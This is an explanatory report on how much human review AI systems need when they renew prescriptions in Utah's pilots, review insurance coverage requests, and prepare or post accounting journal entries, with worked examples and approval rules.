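None of this shows that the AI is more dangerous than a doctor. Approving 250 refills without a known serious error would be equally weak evidence that a doctor is safe, though a doctor has also completed years of training and passed examinations. For a fair comparison, independent reviewers would check both ordinary renewals and AI renewals without knowing which were which.

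### Psychiatric refills, acne and physiotherapy

Utah set pass marks in a separate pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians review the first 250 requests before renewal and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after renewal, with an agreement threshold of 99%.

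In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) compares them:

- August AI renews existing prescriptions for adults in a stable condition. Its system checks pharmacy records and screens for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. It can't start a drug or change a dose.
- Expect Fitness treats women with pelvic pain, incontinence or problems after childbirth. Its AI assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts an exercise plan, which a licensed physical therapist reviews in the first phase.
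- Nolla Health's AI treats mild to moderate acne. It scores the acne from photographs of the face, selects a medicine and can issue both first prescriptions and renewals.

In Nolla's pilot, the AI has the largest role, because it assesses a new complaint and chooses the drug, whereas the renewal systems continue a treatment that a clinician chose. The state limits the pilot to medicines that patients apply to the skin. There are eight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The system must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The agreements call such mandatory barriers "hard stops".

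Two doctors must approve every Nolla prescription in the first stage, which HealthDay says covers 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors, no missed hard stops and the policy office's approval. August AI and Expect Fitness also need written approval from the state before they can reduce human review.

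A 95% threshold allows doctors to disagree with the AI on five of the first 100 patients, and it counts a preference for a milder cream the same as a different diagnosis. The ban on missed hard stops covers some of the worst mistakes, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety if few patients trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients were pregnant or otherwise ineligible and the AI caught all ten, it might still miss about a quarter of such patients in the long run.

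Doctronic's 91% agreement with the first reviewer would fail both Nolla's and Legion's thresholds. Its 97% agreement after a second review would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. The comparison is rough because the companies may not define agreement in the same way, but it shows that passing can depend on whose opinion counts, so a regulatory agreement should specify this before the first case.

The policy office scrutinizes new treatments more heavily than renewals. That makes sense because a new treatment depends on a new diagnosis, but the danger of the drug matters too. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, says the most likely side effects of its medicines are redness, dryness and peeling. Renewing a blood thinner for someone with unnoticed internal bleeding could kill the patient. The office's own principle is to demand more evidence when a mistake would be more harmful and harder to undo.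 By that standard, an AI acting alone is better suited to prescribing acne cream than to renewing blood thinners.

If a serious injury or critical failure occurs in one of the treatment pilots, the company must tell regulators within 24 hours. The AI is then no longer allowed to act alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, called for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

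The state refused the next day. The licensing division and the policy office replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They denied any financial interest and invited the board to examine the results.

This is a better response to the demand for an immediate halt than to the board's main objection, which is to renewals that no doctor assesses first. Phase one avoids that problem, but the pilot is meant to move beyond phase one. However, the board describes refills as they should happen. If many doctors actually approve them from a queue without looking at recent results, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the usual check.

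The state has since given the board a larger role. The state and the board now have a joint working group, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Zach Boyd, the director of the policy office, defended the choice of acne because it is common and "comparatively low risk".

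John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects more broadly to AI practising medicine on its own, though he accepts it as a tool. If it does practise, he would hold it to the same high standards as people, which he doubts it can meet. Utah answers that only a supervised trial can show whether AI meets those standards. That is reasonable, provided that the trial is large enough and someone other than the company judges the results.

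Doctronic's main argument is that patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Faster renewals could save lives, but that 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a quick renewal may not help them. After three months, the policy office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

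It was also unclear at first who would pay for a mistake. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticised the contract on this point and warned that a vendor could later change its system with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The policy office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. Utah now forbids companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure themselves or hold malpractice cover that includes AI. It is less clear how a court would judge the doctor whose name is on a renewal she never saw.

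## Approving and denying health insurance coverage

American health insurers often cover a treatment only if the doctor gets their agreement beforehand, which is called *prior authorisation*. Software now handles much of this process. Most laws governing its use let software approve a request but allow only a clinician to refuse one on medical grounds.

### How an insurer reviews a request

Some of an insurer's checks are administrative, such as whether the patient's plan is still active. Others concern *medical necessity*, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment by accepted clinical standards. Insurers call the whole process utilisation management. According to Mondaq's *California Limits Health Plan Use of AI in Utilization Management*, they use it to pay only for necessary services. Insurers can review a treatment before it starts, during it (for example, while a patient recovers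 in a nursing facility) or afterwards, when the bill arrives.

Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to cover a steroid injection for back pain. The software compares the form and the attached records with the insurer's criteria, which might include how long the pain has lasted and whether the patient has tried physiotherapy. If the request meets every criterion, the software can approve it automatically in seconds. Otherwise, a nurse usually looks at it, and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides whether to refuse it.

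Denials need more oversight than approvals because they override the doctor who examined the patient. Wrongful denials also tend to go unnoticed. In 2023, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests, and only about 12% of those denials were appealed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Anthropic's terms let Claude approve coverage in full without a reviewer, but not deny it.

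### California's SB 1120

California put this distinction into law with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. XIFIN's *California Law Prohibits Health Insurance Companies from Using AI to Deny Healthcare* (2024) notes that the same rule covers delaying or modifying care.

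The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must draw on the patient's own clinical information, and may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) adds that insurers must make sure their tools don't discriminate and are open to audit. The Act also covers insurers' contractors, according to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, so an insurer can't avoid it by outsourcing reviews.

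AI may still collect the records, check them against the criteria and summarise them for the reviewer. Automatic approvals also appear to be lawful, because the ban lists only denying, delaying or modifying care. The wording is not entirely clear, because under the Act only a licensed professional may determine medical necessity, and an approval is arguably such a determination. However, patients have little reason to challenge an approval.

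### Other states and Medicare Advantage

Later state laws set slightly different rules. Texas's Senate Bill 815 (2025) forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make all or part of a decision to deny coverage, but allows them to use one for administrative support and fraud detection. Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025) requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Colorado's new AI law also covers insurance decisions but doesn't require a person to make denials.

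If an insurer's AI recommends denying coverage and a doctor agrees after reading the file, California and Arizona would probably accept the denial. Texas might not, because the software arguably made part of the decision.

Medicare Advantage is the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that federal standards generally override state laws on coverage decisions for these plans. The standards require a plan to consider the patient's medical history, her physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, and to have a physician or another suitable professional review a refusal on medical grounds. These rules resemble SB 1120, and neither sets a minimum time for the review.

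### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

Many states required doctors to review coverage denials made on medical grounds long before they passed laws on AI. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed that this requirement could mean little in practice when they reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade.

Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. When a bill arrived, software checked whether the test or procedure was on the list for the patient's diagnosis, a task that doesn't need machine learning. The software sent mismatches to a medical director. Former employees said the director signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

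Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims. Together, the refusals took about 100 hours of physician time. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken about 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors working full-time for the same two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to cover a vitamin D test that his own doctor had ordered because of bone pain. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but when he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no *previous* deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. For 300,000 claims, that would mean about 15,000 appeals and 285,000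 refusals that nobody reviewed again.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. They did not prevent the treatment under review, but a patient who has paid $350 for one test may decline a later one.

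Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that created the list, argued that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Reading a patient's file adds nothing if the plan never covers the procedure, but van Terheyden's refusal depended on whether he needed the test, and that information was in his file.

PxDx approved claims automatically and a licensed physician signed each denial, but in practice the list determined which claims were denied. The system would be hard to defend under SB 1120, because a doctor who never opens a file can't consider the patient's history. Policyholders have sued Cigna in federal court in California, as The Hospitalist reported, and the company was still contesting the case in October 2026.

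### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known American lawsuit over AI in coverage decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how much more care a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing the patient with similar past patients. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more until he died. His estate and other families sued in November 2023.

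The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and made employees follow it or risk dismissal. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If that target applied to each patient, staff could depart from a 20-day prediction by less than five hours. They would have more discretion over individual stays if the target applied to the average across many patients.

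UnitedHealth rejects this account. Its medical directors make the decisions, not AI, according to its reply in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The company has since narrowed its position on the tool. It denied any use of nH Predict, according to the 2025 ruling, but by 2026 it argued that it had not used the tool before July 2019 and did not use it to make coverage decisions.

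No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had written in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. At that stage he had to assume that the families' allegations were true. His ruling means that an insurer's written promise of human decisions can be enforceable even where state AI laws are not.

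The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed and used nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace physicians' judgement, and what its internal AI Review Board did. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order explicitly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This suggests that they contributed to the increase, but the company could have changed other policies at the same time.

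In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the families' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to 14 September. By August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows. In October the court had still not certified a class.

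### What a 90% reversal rate means

Social media posts often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the families' complaint, which alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, at least 0.18% of the refusals were wrong, but the figures aren't enough to work out how many of the others were.

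*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report from the US health department's inspector general, examined June 2024 requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. The 19 insurers reviewed refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

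The inspector general's summary makes a high reversal rate more believable, but it can't confirm the complaint's figure because it doesn't mention nH Predict and covers a different kind of denial. It covers refusals to admit patients, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying partway through his recovery.

Even when 95% of appeals succeed, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17% to 99%, assuming every reversal corrected a mistake. Out of 1,000 refusals, patients would appeal 180 and the insurer would reverse 171. The low figure assumes that all the unappealed refusals were right, and the high figure assumes that they were all wrong. The true share is probably well inside that range, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Still, an insurer that reverses 95% of the refusals patients appeal can't claim that its first review works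 well.

An insurer can also have high refusal rates without using nH Predict. UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests for rehabilitation facilities and 71% of those for long-term care hospitals, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). According to a company declaration, naviHealth doesn't use the tool for either type of facility. Across the insurers in the HealthDay report, appeals reversed 43% of refusals for rehabilitation facilities and 36% of those for long-term care hospitals.

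### WISeR brings AI review to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation before January 2026. That month, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers 13 kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. It excludes emergencies.

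One technology company reviews the requests in each state. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, software helps check a request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. A provider can skip prior authorisation, but the company then reviews the claim after treatment and before payment.

According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026), CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from denied claims and says it will penalise them for wrong decisions or high appeal rates. This is awkward for a safeguard that depends on clinicians, because the company that supplies the reviewing clinician earns more when that clinician denies a claim, and the penalties help only if patients appeal.

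Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the trial's first six months. Use of the spinal injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to use elsewhere, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not require authorisation, so the new requirement probably caused the drop. Neprash said they could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

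CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans within the first three months, TechTarget reports, citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, which handles reviews for Washington state, to correct its slow reviews (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*). More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to end the trial by 31 December 2026.

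### When the approval is the mistake

The argument for WISeR is that Medicare pays for some services too easily. Skin substitutes, which cover wounds that won't heal, accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the services WISeR covers. The average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, the inspector general warned of "major concerns about fraud, waste, and abuse". Wrong approvals can also expose patients to the risks of unnecessary surgery.

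Whether a person should check an approval depends heavily on the price of the care. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars. If a review costs $200 and catches every wrong approval, reviewing requests for a $21,200 skin substitute breaks even when about 1% of automatic approvals would be wrong. For a $350 blood test, more than half would have to be wrong. Automatic approval therefore makes sense for cheap, low-risk care, and an insurer can set a price above which a clinician reviews every request.

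The company that approves a claim doesn't always pay for it. In *Employers Say United Health Double Dealt With Claims* (Brewer, 2026), large employers that fund their own staff's health plans accuse UnitedHealth of regularly approving bogus claims and collecting undisclosed fees on them. These are allegations, but they show why an employer might want to audit a sample of approvals as well as refusals.

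### Delay without a denial

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February 2026, his clinic told him on arrival that he now needed approval for the injection, so he had to come back about a month later. When CBS News reported his case, the clinic wanted him to make another trip to fill out a form about how he felt, and he had not gone. If he never goes, the statistics will include one fewer injection but no denial.

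A rule that requires a clinician's decision only for refusals does nothing for patients like Curry. California's law is better because it also stops AI from delaying or modifying care on medical grounds, but a request for one more document may not count as either. Doctors in Washington state told Fu that appeals could take weeks (*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*).

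The sorting can also influence the clinician. Cohere Health, which handles requests in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas succeeded on the first try. That is consistent with Cohere's claim, because software that only approves requests can still leave some unapproved. A clinician who reviews those requests knows that each one has already failed a check, and she may be more inclined to refuse it, especially when she is busy.

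An insurer could measure this effect by sending some requests that the software would have approved to the clinician's queue, without marking them. If she refused many of those, the insurer would know she was reacting to the queue and not to the patient's records. It could also count the requests that doctors abandon or resubmit, and publish how long patients wait when the software doesn't approve their requests.

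## Journal entries and the monthly close

An accounting mistake is usually easier to undo than a refusal of medical care, because an accountant can cancel a wrong entry with an opposite one. This makes bookkeeping a natural place to let AI act without prior approval, at least until someone outside the company relies on the figures.

A *journal entry* records a transaction or an adjustment. It has at least one debit and one credit, and total debits must equal total credits. For example, a company that pays $500 in cash for stationery debits an expense account and credits its cash account. *Posting* an entry to the *general ledger*, the company's full set of accounts, updates the balances of the accounts involved. Posting is the execution step, so an AI that prepares entries for someone else to post has a draft-only role.

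In the *monthly close*, accountants finalise the previous month's figures. They add missing entries, compare the ledger with other records such as bank statements (*reconciliation*), investigate unexpected changes and produce financial statements. They then lock the month so that nobody can change it without special permission. The work is slow. *AI Agents for Month-End Close Automation*, from the finance training company Corporate Finance Institute, cites a survey in which only about 53% of businesses finished within six days.

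### One accrual, from timesheet to reversal

Many month-end entries are *accruals*, which record a cost in the month the company incurs it, even if the invoice hasn't arrived. Suppose a consultant works 80 hours in November at $150 an hour and sends her invoice in mid-December. If the company waits for the invoice, its November costs will be $12,000 too low.

The source documents are the consultant's contract, which gives the rate, and her November timesheet, which a project manager has signed. An AI multiplies the hours by the rate, drafts an entry for $12,000 and attaches both documents and a short explanation. An accountant checks the hours and the rate, and makes sure no earlier invoice covered the same work. Once the accountant approves the entry, the software posts it, dated 30 November.

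On 1 December the software posts the opposite entry, called a *reversal*. Staff can then record the invoice as usual without counting the November work twice. Here the invoice comes to $12,300 because the consultant added $300 for travel.

| Entry | Debit | Credit | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accrual, 30 November | Consulting expense | Accrued liabilities | $12,000 |
| Reversal, 1 December | Accrued liabilities | Consulting expense | $12,000 |
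| Invoice, 14 December | Consulting expense | Accounts payable | $12,300 |

November bears $12,000 of the cost, and December bears the $300 that the estimate missed.

Suppose the AI had also counted 20 hours from October that the company had already paid for. The accrual would have been $15,000, and it would still have balanced because both sides would have been wrong by the same amount. The reversal would also have been $15,000, so the total over the two months would have been correct. The mistake would only have overstated November's expenses and understated December's.

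### Segregation of duties

*Segregation of duties* means that no one person controls a transaction from start to finish. For journal entries, the basic rule is that whoever prepares an entry should not approve it. A second person may notice a mistake, and a dishonest preparer would need an accomplice. Without the rule, an employee could record fees for a fictitious consultant and approve the entry himself.

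*AccountAgent* (2026) describes an AI accounting system whose access rights prevent any single role from both recording and approving a transaction. AI might make this rule easier to follow in a small team, because if AI prepares an entry, the accountant who would otherwise have prepared it can review it. Garner Health, an American company with almost 750 employees, has only four people in accounting, according to CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*. The company's finance chief says that Claude generates work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close.

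That works only if she doesn't also control the AI's settings. An employee who can raise the limit for automatic posting can let through an entry that nobody else will see. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told CFO Upside that companies should separate the people who configure AI tools from those who approve the results. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives the same advice. COSO is sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, and many public companies use its general framework to assess their controls.

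The rule is harder to apply when one AI system prepares an entry, checks it and writes the explanation for the approver. A company could satisfy the access rules by giving the preparing and checking agents separate user accounts. But if both agents run on the same model and misread the timesheet in the same way, the check is of little use. In the $15,000 example, the explanation would probably list 100 hours of work by the consultant in November, and an accountant who read nothing else would have no reason to object.

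COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, or comparing an AI's output with a fixed calculation. This can catch a misreading, but it is less useful if someone filed the October timesheet in the November folder, because every model would work from the same wrong documents. The approver is more likely to catch that mistake if she opens the timesheet and works out the figure herself before reading the AI's explanation. For an entry this simple, that takes a minute or two.

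How a reviewer checks entries also affects what evidence the company must keep. Under COSO's working definition, a company *relies* on AI when it uses the output as evidence that a financial control works. If an AI matches entries to their documents and a manager approves them from the AI's output alone, the company is relying on it. COSO then expects records of the prompt, settings and model version, reasons for any sampling, and proof that someone resolved the exceptions. If an accountant repeats the matching herself for all or a sample of the entries, the company is not relying on the AI and may need less evidence. This gives companies a reason to check the matches themselves, but COSO sets no minimum sample, and repeating five matches out of 5,000 would prove little.

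### What the law and auditors require

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company must each certify its periodic financial reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and presents the company's finances fairly, and accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

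The Act doesn't require a person to approve each journal entry, so a company may let software post them. The officers must still be able to show that the controls over that software work. They also can't hand the certification to an AI, which makes it the clearest example in this area of finance of an action reserved for a person.

Segregation of duties offers little protection when a senior executive orders both the preparer and the approver to cooperate. Auditors call this *management override*. At the telecoms company WorldCom, executives had accountants post entries that turned billions of dollars of operating costs into assets, which made profits look higher. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, therefore requires them to test journal entries for signs of fraud. Its standard AS 2401 lists several warning signs, such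 as:

- an entry in an unrelated or rarely used account
- an entry by someone who doesn't normally make them
- an entry at the end of the period, or after the close, with little or no explanation
- a round number.

AI could make some of these signs less useful. An account that an AI uses to post thousands of entries a month won't stand out, even if an executive asked for one of them. Entries without explanations will also become rare, because a language model can write a fluent explanation for any entry. A company can help its auditors by recording who requested each entry as well as which account posted it.

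COSO published its AI guidance on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance is voluntary and advises companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need evidence. In July 2024, PCAOB staff described early uses of generative AI in auditing and financial reporting. The PCAOB's amended standards on auditors' own analysis of electronic records apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Neither the staff's description nor the amended standards set rules for AI that posts a company's entries.

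### Products that draft and products that post

Oracle's ledger agent reconciles accounts and drafts any necessary journal entries for a person to review and approve, according to *The Dawn of Touchless Finance Operations* (Causey, 2025). Its payments agent prepares a payment and completes it with the supplier or bank after a person approves it. SAP leaves more of the choice to the customer. It says on its *Financial Closing Assistant* page that users control how far its agents engage in journal postings, so the agents' role could differ between customers.

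Digits (2026) sells a ledger that records transactions automatically as they arrive and sends the uncertain ones to an accountant. When a cost needs spreading over several months, the software drafts a schedule. The accountant approves it once, and the monthly entries then run automatically. If a company pays $24,000 for a year's insurance, one approval covers twelve entries of $2,000. But if the company cancels the policy in May, someone has to remember to stop the schedule.

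At Pamarco, which makes components for printing machines, Microsoft's agents check every hour for closing tasks that are ready and run them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco’s Close* reports that the company has automated about 40% of its month-end tasks, while employees handle exceptions and approvals.

Advisers disagree about whether AI should post entries without approval. Corporate Finance Institute says that in a well-designed system an agent never does. COSO accepts automatic posting in one example, in which an AI matches records during reconciliation. The AI may post a match only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample is checked afterwards.

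COSO's approach is more realistic for large volumes of routine entries, but it depends heavily on the confidence scores. *Learning from Accountants* (2026) describes PredictAP, a product that sends an invoice to a person when the AI's confidence in the supplier, property or ledger account is low. The paper also warns that scores can be accurate on average but unreliable for some individual predictions.

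Suppose an AI posts 5,000 entries a month with a stated confidence of 99%. It gets 99.5% of the 4,900 entries for familiar suppliers right, but only 75% of the 100 entries for new suppliers. Overall, about 99% of the entries are correct, which matches the stated confidence. Yet new suppliers account for about 25 of the 50 errors, despite making up only 2% of the entries. A company could avoid many of these errors by sending every entry for a new supplier to an accountant, whatever its confidence score.

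### Faster closes, and accountants who trust uncertain answers

The best field evidence on accountants who use AI comes from Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), which combines a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms. A company that sells AI accounting software supplied the records. Most of the accountants surveyed used that company's software, but only about 10% used AI in their daily work, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

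In one study, firms using AI closed their books 7.5 days sooner each month. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the study at length, gives the average close as about 21.6 days, so AI would cut it to about 14.1. Accountants using AI also supported 55% more clients a week and spent less of their time on data entry. They used 12% more ledger accounts, for example by recording bonuses and benefits separately instead of as payroll.

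These differences don't prove that AI caused the improvement. Choi and Xie note in their trial registration that the firms chose whether to use AI, and well-organised firms may be more likely both to adopt new software and to close quickly. A ledger with more accounts is more detailed but not necessarily more accurate. In a small pilot experiment, the researchers assigned AI at random, and the participants who received it categorised transactions faster and more accurately. That is stronger evidence, but the experiment didn't cover a full close.

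*AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that more experienced accountants used AI more for categorising transactions and less for accruals. They also stepped in when the AI reported low confidence, whereas junior staff often accepted answers it had marked as uncertain. This looks like automation bias, and it makes review less reliable when the AI's doubtful entries go to whoever is available. Those entries should go to the accountants most likely to overrule the software. A firm that gives all its routine entries to AI may also find it harder to train such accountants.

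### From AccountingBench to the models of 2026

In 2025 the research company Penrose tested whether AI models could keep a real software company's books for a year. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's figures after the first month, but their errors built up over the following months. Each month starts from the previous month's balances, so an uncorrected mistake carries over into later months.

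Those models are now old. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) reports on nine newer ones. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at month-end, such as reconciling accounts, posting entries and calculating accruals. They also listed the requirements for a correct answer to each task, almost 14 on average. Every model attempted every task eight times. An AI judge marked the answers, and it agreed with human graders on 97% of requirements.

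Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the requirements on average. Complete answers were much rarer, and the most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 2.6% of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts. Accruals and supporting schedules were the hardest category for almost every model. Fable 5 met 51.0% of the requirements there, compared with 59.4% for reconciliation.

An answer must be entirely right to pass, so one with 13 correct points out of 14 fails. That standard is reasonable in accounting, because a single wrong account can make an otherwise correct entry wrong. Mercor, which makes tests and training data for AI, built the benchmark with Ramp, a finance software company, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the scores may already be out of date.

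Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* attributes most model failures to faulty reasoning rather than missing information. For example, a model may find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final entry. An approver who sees only the entry would miss this, so she should also see a list of the discrepancies the AI found and what it did about each.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (September 2026) found a similar weakness in entries for digital assets such as Bitcoin. Even with three attempts at each entry, the best model got only 56.78% of them fully correct. In the best of three attempts, 97.8% of the amounts were correct, but the models more often chose the wrong account or left out a line. Automatic checks that an entry balances and that its amount matches the invoice won't catch this kind of mistake. The paper warns that "a benchmark pass is not authorization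 to post autonomously to production books".

### An approval table

A company can use this evidence to set rules for which entries need approval. The table below gives example rules for a medium-sized company, and larger or smaller companies would set different dollar limits. If an entry's features fall into different columns, the strictest column applies.

| Feature | AI posts automatically | Accountant approves, then AI posts | AI drafts, controller decides and posts |
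|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $5,000 | $5,001 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Entry type | Exact bank match, or recurring entry from an approved schedule | Accrual or other estimate, or a new invoice | Manual adjustment to revenue |
| Novelty | Same supplier and accounts in each of the last three months | New supplier, or unusual account for this supplier | No established accounting treatment |
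| Period | Open | Open, but after the deadline for routine entries | Closed |

A *controller* is the manager in charge of a company's accounting. Ordinary software rules should sort the journal entries, because if an AI judged how novel its own entries were, it would be deciding how much supervision it needed.

| Entry | Deciding feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 of insurance from an approved schedule | None | AI posts it |
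| $12,000 accrual for the consultant | Amount and estimate | Accountant approves it |
| $900 invoice from a new software supplier | New invoice and new supplier | Accountant approves it |
| $3,000 correction to October's revenue after October has closed | Revenue and closed period | Controller decides and posts it |

The $900 invoice shows why a limit on amounts isn't enough. A first invoice may be fraudulent, and if the AI puts it in the wrong account, later invoices may end up there too. The $3,000 correction is also small, but managers have already seen the October figures. Someone should decide whether to reopen October or record the correction in the current month.

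The company would also need a monthly cap on the total that AI can post to each account. Before the close ends, accountants should check a sample of the automatic entries, including some with high confidence scores.

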